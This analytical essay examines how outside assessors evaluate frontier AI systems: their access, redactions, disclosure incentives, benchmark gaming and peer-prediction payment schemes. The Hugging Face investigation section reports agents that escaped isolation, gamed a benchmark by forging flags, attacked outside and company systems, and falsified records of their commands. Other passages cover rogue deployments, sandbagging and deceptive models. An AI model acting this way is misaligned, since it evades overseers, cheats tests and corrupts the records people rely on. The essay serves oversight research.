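Assessors may also test a different version from the one the public uses, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. In 2026, UK AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. One version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes about one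 time in four, so this is weak evidence that the later version was better. But someone who knew only the model's name couldn't tell which result applied to their version.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends new tests after any major change to a system, such as a new tool or extra training for a particular field. The institute's light automated tests took a few days to run, and its most thorough tests took several weeks. The institute thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

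METR has had some of the widest access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. METR couldn't have settled this by testing only public models, because the answer also depends on each company's internal monitoring.

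METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For one review, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of another report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

Readers of such a review have to trust the assessor in a way that readers of a public benchmark don't. In a forum post on outside risk assessment, Buck, of Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for turning private facts into public conclusions, though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. When an assessor reports a fact that readers can't check, they only have to trust that it is true. If the assessor instead writes that things look fine "based on private facts", they also have to trust its judgement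 about what those facts mean.

### When silence is bad news

A developer may keep an assessor's result private because it is unfavourable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that keeping a bad result private doesn't mislead buyers if they know the result exists, the seller can't falsify it, and publishing it costs nothing.

Suppose an outside test is equally likely to rate a system weak, middling or strong, and buyers value a weak system at 20, a middling one at 50 and a strong one at 80. If no developer published anything, buyers would value every system at the average, 50.

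1. A developer with a strong result gains by publishing it, because buyers then value its system at 80 instead of 50.
2. Buyers now know that a silent developer has a weak or middling result, and value its system at 35. A developer with a middling result therefore publishes too, and gets 50.
3. Only developers with weak results are left, so buyers value a silent developer's system at 20. Silence no longer hides anything.

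The argument fails when buyers don't know whether a system was tested. Suppose 60% of systems are tested, regardless of quality, and developers of untested systems can't prove that no test took place. Out of 300 systems, 120 are untested, with an average value of 50, and 60 have weak results, with a value of 20 each. If the 120 developers with better results publish them, buyers value a silent developer's system at (120 × 50 + 60 × 20)/180, or 40. A developer with a weak result therefore gains 20 by hiding it, while one with a middling result still does better by publishing.

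| Chance that a test took place | Buyers' valuation after silence | Gain from hiding a weak result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 46 | 26 |

Developers who hide weak results gain at the expense of developers with untested systems, whose true average value is 50. The same happens on Chatbot Arena when developers withhold the scores of private variants. For a dangerous capability, the unfavourable result is a high score, so a developer's silence should raise a regulator's estimate of how capable the system is.

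A developer may stay silent about a result for other innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret or keeping useful information from attackers. The more often such reasons apply, the easier it is for a developer with a bad result to claim one.

Buck discusses whether an assessor should mark developers down for refusing access. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer that has done surprisingly badly is better off refusing access. But if it assumes the worst, its ratings no longer reflect what it believes, and developers can dismiss them. According to Buck, this happened to AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies. It marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible. In the example where 60% of systems are tested, an assessor that assumed the worst would value every silent developer's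 system at 20. This would remove the reward for hiding a weak result, but would give untested systems less than half their average value.

A rated party may also know of better ways to measure its own performance and choose which to mention. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models this choice. In the model, the rated party prefers to reveal a measure that separates the hardest tasks from the rest, and to conceal one that separates the easiest. An evaluator who knows which tasks are hardest will make allowances for them, while one who knows which are easiest will expect more. One interpretation for AI testing is that developers who behave in the same way will readily tell an assessor which questions are unfairly difficult, but not which ones have an easy shortcut. Wang, Jordan and colleagues also find that the rated party sometimes prefers to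 reveal a measure with noise added, and that this can leave the evaluator better off than full concealment.

METR let any company withdraw from its four-company report without public notice at any point before the company approved the use of its private information, so a company's absence can be hard to interpret. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies in such a scheme would receive bad findings, and half of those withdrew, along with one in ten of the others. Of the 78 companies left, 15, or 19%, would have bad findings, so a reader who saw only those 78 would underestimate how common bad findings are. METR allowed withdrawal to persuade companies to join, and without it there might have been no report.

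METR opens its reports by stating whether a developer removed anything important to the conclusions, beyond the redactions noted in the text. This tells readers something about the missing material without revealing it. The statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and METR acknowledges that the four-company report omits some interesting supporting details without specific notice.

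### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

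Wijk and colleagues found that some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and that agents given these tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", pieces of data that are meant to prove a successful break-in. The agents hesitated to use these flags because they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have received passing scores on tasks that no one can do. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring system worked.

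The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Testing one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a large group can do.

Even the raw records were not completely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. These falsifications were small, but an assessor who relies on a developer's internal records has to consider that the system may have altered them.

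The investigators visited OpenAI for two days at the end of July and returned twice in August, spending six days there in total. They went back partly because they had pointed out that their set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them a fuller one. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

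OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

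Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected what they wrote and redacted. They stand by their conclusions. The report is very unflattering to OpenAI, so this concern clearly didn't stop them from publishing serious findings, but readers can't tell what a less cautious draft would have added.

### Pledges and dismissals

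In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside access. Both companies planned to embed assessors, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

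Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he says that talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's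 email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she says she had been given the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, that they did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says its investigation found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter doesn't mention. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and says it has never dismissed anyone for that reason. It hasn't published details of the alleged violations, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders lack the evidence to decide between the two accounts.

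The dismissals could affect outside assessments whichever account is correct. Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for, or which tests gave odd results. If they don't know what they may share, the cautious ones will say less. According to Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

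The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR, but this hasn't happened so far. On 22 October, METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November.

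### The terms that followed

The pledges left open who would control publication. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

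On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The next table compares four of these arrangements, using details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

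| Assessor and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
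| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers bad behaviour in a single large training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Goodfire is therefore closer to a consultant than to an assessor that mainly informs the public.

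According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, and that this is only the first phase. Critics say the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees they can talk to. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff. Zvi adds that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

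The choice of staff matters because a developer can mislead an assessor without saying anything false. If three of 20 engineers know about a problem and an assessor speaks to five chosen at random, the assessor has a 60% chance of speaking to at least one of the three. If OpenAI chooses the five, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and readers of the report can't know what it is. But OpenAI may choose the people who know most about each subject, which would help the assessor.

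Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers then know that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires. Their suspicion will be weaker than in the three-level example, because OpenAI may also withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons.

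Anthropic's terms for SecureBio look weaker because Anthropic could block the review. But Anthropic has announced that the review is under way, so people would notice if it never appeared. Anthropic could still insist on changes before approving it, and those would be much harder to notice.

### Who pays, and who can end the relationship

METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI systems, though companies give it free access to their models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of this access. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably have paid for this. Free use of public models is therefore a minor conflict of interest. Access to internal models and records is a more serious one, because METR can't buy it elsewhere.

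Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, show what can happen when the rated party pays. They originally charged investors, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose mostly for bonds that offered S&P higher fees or were of lower quality, where it had more reason to be generous.

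The bond ratings are much better evidence on payment than the simulated market for AI ratings, where the effect of paid evaluators was based on two runs. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in their quality can't easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up. The comparison with METR is imperfect because METR charges no fee, but a developer that can end an assessor's access has influence similar to that of a customer that can take its business elsewhere. Overly generous ratings are also harder to detect for AI systems than for bonds, since a bond default is obvious but a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

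METR says it depends on good relationships with developers. In the four-company report, this influenced both the option to withdraw silently and METR's fairly high bar for challenging redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, but it is unclear whether METR would have cut similar claims that flattered a developer as readily. By contrast, Buck, who works at Redwood, says that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence.

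There is also evidence that dependence on access doesn't prevent criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and surveys of this kind rarely get accurate answers easily. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This case shows that an assessor can publish a clearly unfavourable review and keep its access, though one case can't show that developers never punish criticism.

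### What rules require

Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't choose them or send them away, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary pledge known as the White House accord. It provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models, and protection for assessors from retaliation by the companies.

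Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They are exempt from the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. Signing is voluntary, and the company chooses the evaluator.

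Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for requiring developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure evaluators have funding and access. Anthropic says this would go further than California and New York laws did at the time. If the funding didn't come from the developer under review, an assessor would have less to lose by publishing a bad result.

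METR's own October proposal focuses on what assessors need once they have access. METR recommends that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reports disclose limits on access and redactions. Ideally, assessors should have the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions. Private interviews would directly address the problem of hand-picked staff if the assessor also chose whom to interview.

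A public register would be easy to add to any of these rules. Developers would have to list each outside assessment when it begins, with the assessor's name, the model version and the expected publication date, but no results. In the three-level example, readers who don't know whether a test took place value a silent developer's system at 40. With a complete register, they would value it at 20 if the developer had listed a test and at 50 if it hadn't. A developer could still cite trade secrets or security to justify not publishing, but it could no longer let readers assume that no one had tested the system.

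## Two proposals: relying less on scores and paying for honest reports

Better access and a public register would help readers learn what assessors found, but they wouldn't reduce what a developer gains from an inflated score or reward an assessor for careful work that nobody checks. Economists have studied both problems. One proposal is for readers to commit to relying less on scores that developers can inflate. Another, called peer prediction, is to pay assessors according to how their reports relate to other assessors' reports. Nobody has measured how strongly developers or assessors would respond, so the worked examples for both proposals use illustrative numbers.

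### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. The natural action is what a person would do if nobody were judging them, and gaming ability is how easily they can improve on it when somebody is. In AI testing, the natural action would be the score a system gets if its developer ignores the test. As the stakes rise, developers raise their scores, and those with more gaming ability raise them more. Scores then reveal more about gaming ability and less about the systems.

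Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, put this into a simple equation. With the natural action renamed "quality", it reads

score = quality + m × b × gaming ability.

Here b is the weight readers put on the score, so an extra point raises their opinion of the system by b. m is larger when more depends on that opinion or when the test is easier to game. Each further point of inflation takes more effort than the last, so the developer inflates the score by m × b × gaming ability, where the effort of adding another point would equal the benefit.

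Suppose that quality and gaming ability are independent, that each has a variance of 1, and that both are measured from their averages. If m is 2 and readers take scores at face value (b = 1), four fifths of the variance in scores comes from gaming. Readers who notice this cut their weight to 0.2. Developers then have less reason to game, so the scores become more reliable and readers raise their weight to 0.86. The swings gradually shrink until b settles at 0.5, where

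best weight = 1 / (1 + m² × b²) = 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5.

At that point the score is quality plus gaming ability, and it explains half the variance in quality. A system one unit above average in quality, from a developer with average gaming ability, gets the same score as an average system from a developer whose gaming ability is one unit above average. The next table shows where readers settle at different stakes.

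| m | Weight readers settle on | Variance in quality the score explains | Variance in gaming ability the score explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |

Gaming does this damage only because some developers do it more than others. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, readers could subtract the inflation.

*Muddled Information* shows that letting more people see a score can make it less useful to those who already relied on it, because the larger audience raises the stakes. A benchmark that served a few researchers well may become less accurate once developers cite it in product launches. Gaming also matters more when systems are close in quality, since halving the spread in quality has the same effect in the model as doubling m. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*,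 find that the leading models are getting closer together, so scores may be losing accuracy at the top even if developers game no more than before.

Some evidence suggests that developers game AI tests. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. Developers can also game tests without planning to mislead anyone. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers learn from past results which spending raises scores fastest, which is partly why scores come to overstate what customers get.

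Ho and colleagues looked for gaming by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and once from ten that they hadn't. The estimates from the optimised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, which they consider small. This is reassuring about average gaming, but readers are misled when some developers game more than others. The average would also be 0.12 if one model in ten gained 1.2 units and the others gained nothing.

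### Committing to a lower weight

Readers who settle at 0.5 are making the best use of the scores they see. They could still do better by promising in advance to use a lower weight, because developers would then game less. If readers estimate quality as b × score, their error is (b − 1) × quality + m × b² × gaming ability, and so

expected squared error = (1 − b)² + m² × b⁴.

The table gives the result when m is 2.

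| Weight on the score (b) | Variance in quality the score explains | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.65 |
| 0.42 (best commitment) | 59% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 (where readers settle) | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 (face value) | 20% | 4.00 |

When readers ignore a score, no one has a reason to inflate it, so it is perfectly informative but useless to them. Taking scores at face value is four times worse than ignoring them. The best weight to give a score is about 0.42, which reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.46.

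This is because underusing the score slightly, with a weight just below 0.5, adds very little error. If readers lower the weight to 0.49, gaming falls, which cuts their error by about 0.010, while underusing the score adds less than 0.001. As they lower the weight further, the error from underuse grows faster than the benefit from reduced gaming, and the two balance at 0.42.

The promise is hard to keep because, once developers have responded to a weight of 0.42, readers would do best to switch to a weight of 0.59, which would cut their error to 0.41. But if developers expected the switch, they would game the scores more from the start, and readers' error would return to 0.5.

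The gain is also modest. A commitment reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.29 when m is 1, and from 0.80 to 0.77 when m is 10. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger when quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. In an extreme case, where the developers of the best systems are almost exactly those least able to game, a commitment turns scores from nearly useless to nearly perfect.

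### Who could keep such a promise

Frankel and Kartik give Google as an example of an organisation with enough influence to benefit. Websites adapt specifically to Google's ranking rule, so Google can reduce gaming by making the rule less sensitive to things that websites can manipulate. But a college that competes with many others has little effect on how students prepare for admissions tests, so underusing test scores only makes its own admissions less accurate.

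Most buyers of AI systems are in the colleges' position, but a regulator, or a government that buys for all its departments, might have enough influence. For example, it could announce that it will treat a 10-point lead on a public benchmark as a 4-point lead in quality, and keep to this even when its own analysts recommend treating it as 6. Writing the rule into law or a procurement policy would make the promise more credible.

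An organisation that publishes an index can commit to the weights inside it, but not to how readers use the total. It can still shift weight away from the tests that are easiest to game, as Artificial Analysis did when it gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tests in a given set a developer would have to train on to rank its own model above a given group of competitors. This measure could help identify which leaderboards are easy to rig, though not which developers would try.

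The advice to rely less on scores is bad if the effort behind them is useful. The basic model assumes that gaming produces nothing of value. Frankel and Kartik also consider readers who care about gaming ability itself, such as a buyer who wants a developer that can quickly train a model for any task. When m is 2 and readers put more than half their weight on gaming ability, they should rely on the score more than they would without a commitment.

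Raman and colleagues assume that developers' effort creates real capability. Using data from Arena and OpenRouter, they find that developers improve more in categories where they lag behind competitors. If these gains reflect real capability, giving scores less weight would also weaken a useful incentive. Arena's votes can't show whether they do, because training a model to please voters also raises its results.

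Developers may want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The same calculation works with the sign of the gaming term reversed. However, regulators often care whether a system has crossed a threshold, and the main results cover only rules in which the decision changes in proportion to the score, so they don't determine where a threshold should go.

Setting the weight also requires knowing m and how much developers differ in gaming ability. If assessors ran the altered tasks from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* on every leading developer's models and allowed for any difference in difficulty, they would have a rough estimate of which developers game more. A regulator that chose a weight without such an estimate could easily do worse than readers who adjust to the scores they see.

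### Paying assessors who agree

Peer prediction is meant for cases where assessors might guess, copy or lie and nobody knows the right answer. It therefore compares each assessor's report with other assessors' reports. The simplest version pays an assessor whenever their report matches that of another assessor chosen at random.

Suppose that several assessors judge whether each of many AI systems can do a certain job, and that half of the systems can. An honest assessor who tests a system is right 80% of the time, and different assessors' errors are independent. Two honest assessors agree when they are both right or both wrong:

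0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

If assessors are paid 1 for a match and testing a system takes effort worth 0.03, honest assessors net 0.65 on average. An assessor who guessed while the others were honest would match them half the time and earn 0.50. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to guess.

However, assessors can agree more often by not testing. They could all call a system capable if its developer's name starts with A to M. They would then always agree and earn 1, though their reports would be worthless. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the more realistic example of students marking each other's essays, who can judge by length or grammar without reading for content. Assessors of AI systems could similarly judge by the developer's reputation.

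Some versions of peer prediction subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, which they estimate by comparing reports on different systems. This stops assessors from profiting by always answering "yes", because their answers would match just as often on different systems. But the alphabet rule gives different answers for different systems, so assessors who follow it still earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while honest ones earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18, before the cost of testing.

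Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on assessors' reports can avoid this problem in every setting, unless its designer knows in advance how the assessors' signals are distributed. When careful work takes effort, there is always some setting in which every assessor earns more by relying on an easily observed cue than by working honestly. The scheme can detect that assessors agree, but not whether testing or a shared shortcut led them to agree. In some experiments with people, participants reported truthfully, but in another they coordinated on uninformative answers.

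### Checking some reports against the truth

A simpler scheme does without agreement between assessors. With probability p, a trusted expert establishes the right answer, and the assessor earns 1 for a correct report. Otherwise the assessor gets a fixed payment whatever they reported. An honest assessor is right 80% of the time and one who copies the cue is right 50% of the time, so honesty pays more if

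0.8p − 0.03 > 0.5p,

which means that p must exceed 0.03/0.3, or 10%.

One might expect that replacing the fixed payment with payment for agreement would make fewer checks necessary. Honest assessors then earn more than assessors who all copy the cue only if

0.8p + 0.68 × (1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.5p + (1 − p).

This requires p to exceed 0.35/0.62, or about 56%. An assessor whose colleagues were all copying would still do best to copy too until p passed about 66%. Paying for agreement makes honesty harder to achieve here, because the checks also have to outweigh the reward for copying.

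Gao and colleagues prove a more general version. They identify a condition under which using checks alone never requires checking more often than combining checks with peer prediction. They show that, under natural assumptions, every general peer-prediction scheme they know of meets this condition. With checks alone, honesty is also each assessor's best choice whatever the others do, so assessors don't have to predict each other's behaviour as strategic voters do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that this approach worked well over three years of peer marking in a large class.

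The share of reports that must be checked depends on how much careful testing costs relative to the payment. If testing costs 0.2 instead of 0.03, 67% of reports need to be checked. If it costs more than 0.3, even checking every report isn't enough, and the payment has to rise. Thorough tests of an AI system can take weeks, so a small bonus for accuracy would probably have little effect.

### Tests with language models

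Researchers have also tried versions of peer prediction in which language models write the reports and other models score them. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the scoring model whether two reports come from the same source, instead of asking which is better. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1.

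If the scoring model recognises 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the score is 0.7. Random answers give a score of zero. The idea relies on the data processing inequality, a mathematical result which implies that rewriting a report without going back to the source can't add information about the source. Distorting an honest report should therefore reduce the information it has in common with the other assessors' reports.

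Robertson and Koyejo tested this in ten domains: two sets of translations, seven sets of summaries, and reviews of scientific papers. In each domain, they gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 sets of instructions, some to do the task faithfully or in a particular style and others to distort the content or make little effort. GPT-4o-mini then answered the same-source question and, for comparison, judged which reports were better.

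The next table shows how often each method scored a pair of faithful reports above a pair in which one report was faithful and the other was distorted or careless. Random guessing would give 0.5. The quality judge could see the source, and its results combine many comparisons.

| Test | Same-source question | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten domains | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Reviews of scientific papers | 0.54 | 0.48 |
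| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Same summaries, worst result from four alterations | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The alterations changed the surface of the text, for example by switching the case of every fifth letter or adding a row of X's. The same-source question held up much better than the quality judge. But all four alterations raised the raw same-source scores, so a developer or assessor could still use them to inflate a published figure.

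When Robertson and Koyejo repeated the test in two domains with Llama 3.3-70B, the quality judge with access to the source separated good reports from bad ones better than the same-source question did. The advantage of asking about shared information may therefore be smaller with a more capable judge.

A more basic limit is that reports can share information that isn't true. In a test on news articles, the same-source method gave human-written summaries an average of 0.64 and summaries with an invented conspiracy theory 0.62. The quality judge did far worse, giving the human-written summaries 0.23 and the conspiracy summaries 0.70. Still, the same-source method barely distinguished the two, so it isn't enough on its own to rate an assessor. Robertson and Koyejo recommend using it alongside field-specific judgement, and they did not test reports written to overlap with others as much as possible.

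Of the ten domains, scientific reviews are the most similar to capability ratings, because a reviewer has to judge the work as well as describe it. They also gave the weakest result, barely better than guessing. Two honest reviewers may notice different things about the same paper, and so may two honest assessors of an AI system.

Robertson and Koyejo told their models how to behave and did not reward them for high scores. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a model on the rewards. Their method asks a small "expert" model how likely it thinks one participant's answer is, before and after it sees another participant's answer:

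reward = log P(answer B, after seeing answer A) − log P(answer B).

If seeing answer A raises the probability of answer B from 25% to 50%, the participant who gave answer A earns log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that earned high rewards. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

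In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction scores to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Asking a model to judge answers directly was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. This is encouraging for assessors who must judge systems more capable than their own tools.

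These results depend on who else is answering. For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected answers from four copies of one model and told only one of them to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority from the start. Their theory covers a single participant who lies while the others are honest. It doesn't cover collusion, which they describe as a difficult open problem.

### What AI ratings would need

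Peer prediction needs several assessors who judge the same systems independently and whose pay depends on their reports. AI evaluation mostly lacks both. Few organisations get access to any one unreleased model, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and most visitors to Chatbot Arena have no financial reason to vote carefully. More assessors and better incentives would still not remove errors that the assessors share. Two honest assessors who relied on the same leaked benchmark would both be wrong, and they would be rewarded because their reports agreed.

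Checking reports against the truth can catch such errors, but only if someone knows the truth. These checks are feasible for parts of an assessor's work, such as the stored answers in a mathematics benchmark or METR's decisions about which runs were cheating. A report that a system can't do something dangerous is much harder to check, because repeated failures don't prove that the system can't do it.

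One way round this is to give assessors some test systems whose capabilities the organiser already knows. The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar in its exercise on sandbagging, where the organisers knew which models were underperforming. Its auditors did no better than guessing. If the same were true in the example with spot checks, honest work and copying would both be right 50% of the time, and no rate of checking would make the extra effort of honest work worthwhile. For sandbagging, assessors need better methods before paying them for accuracy can help.
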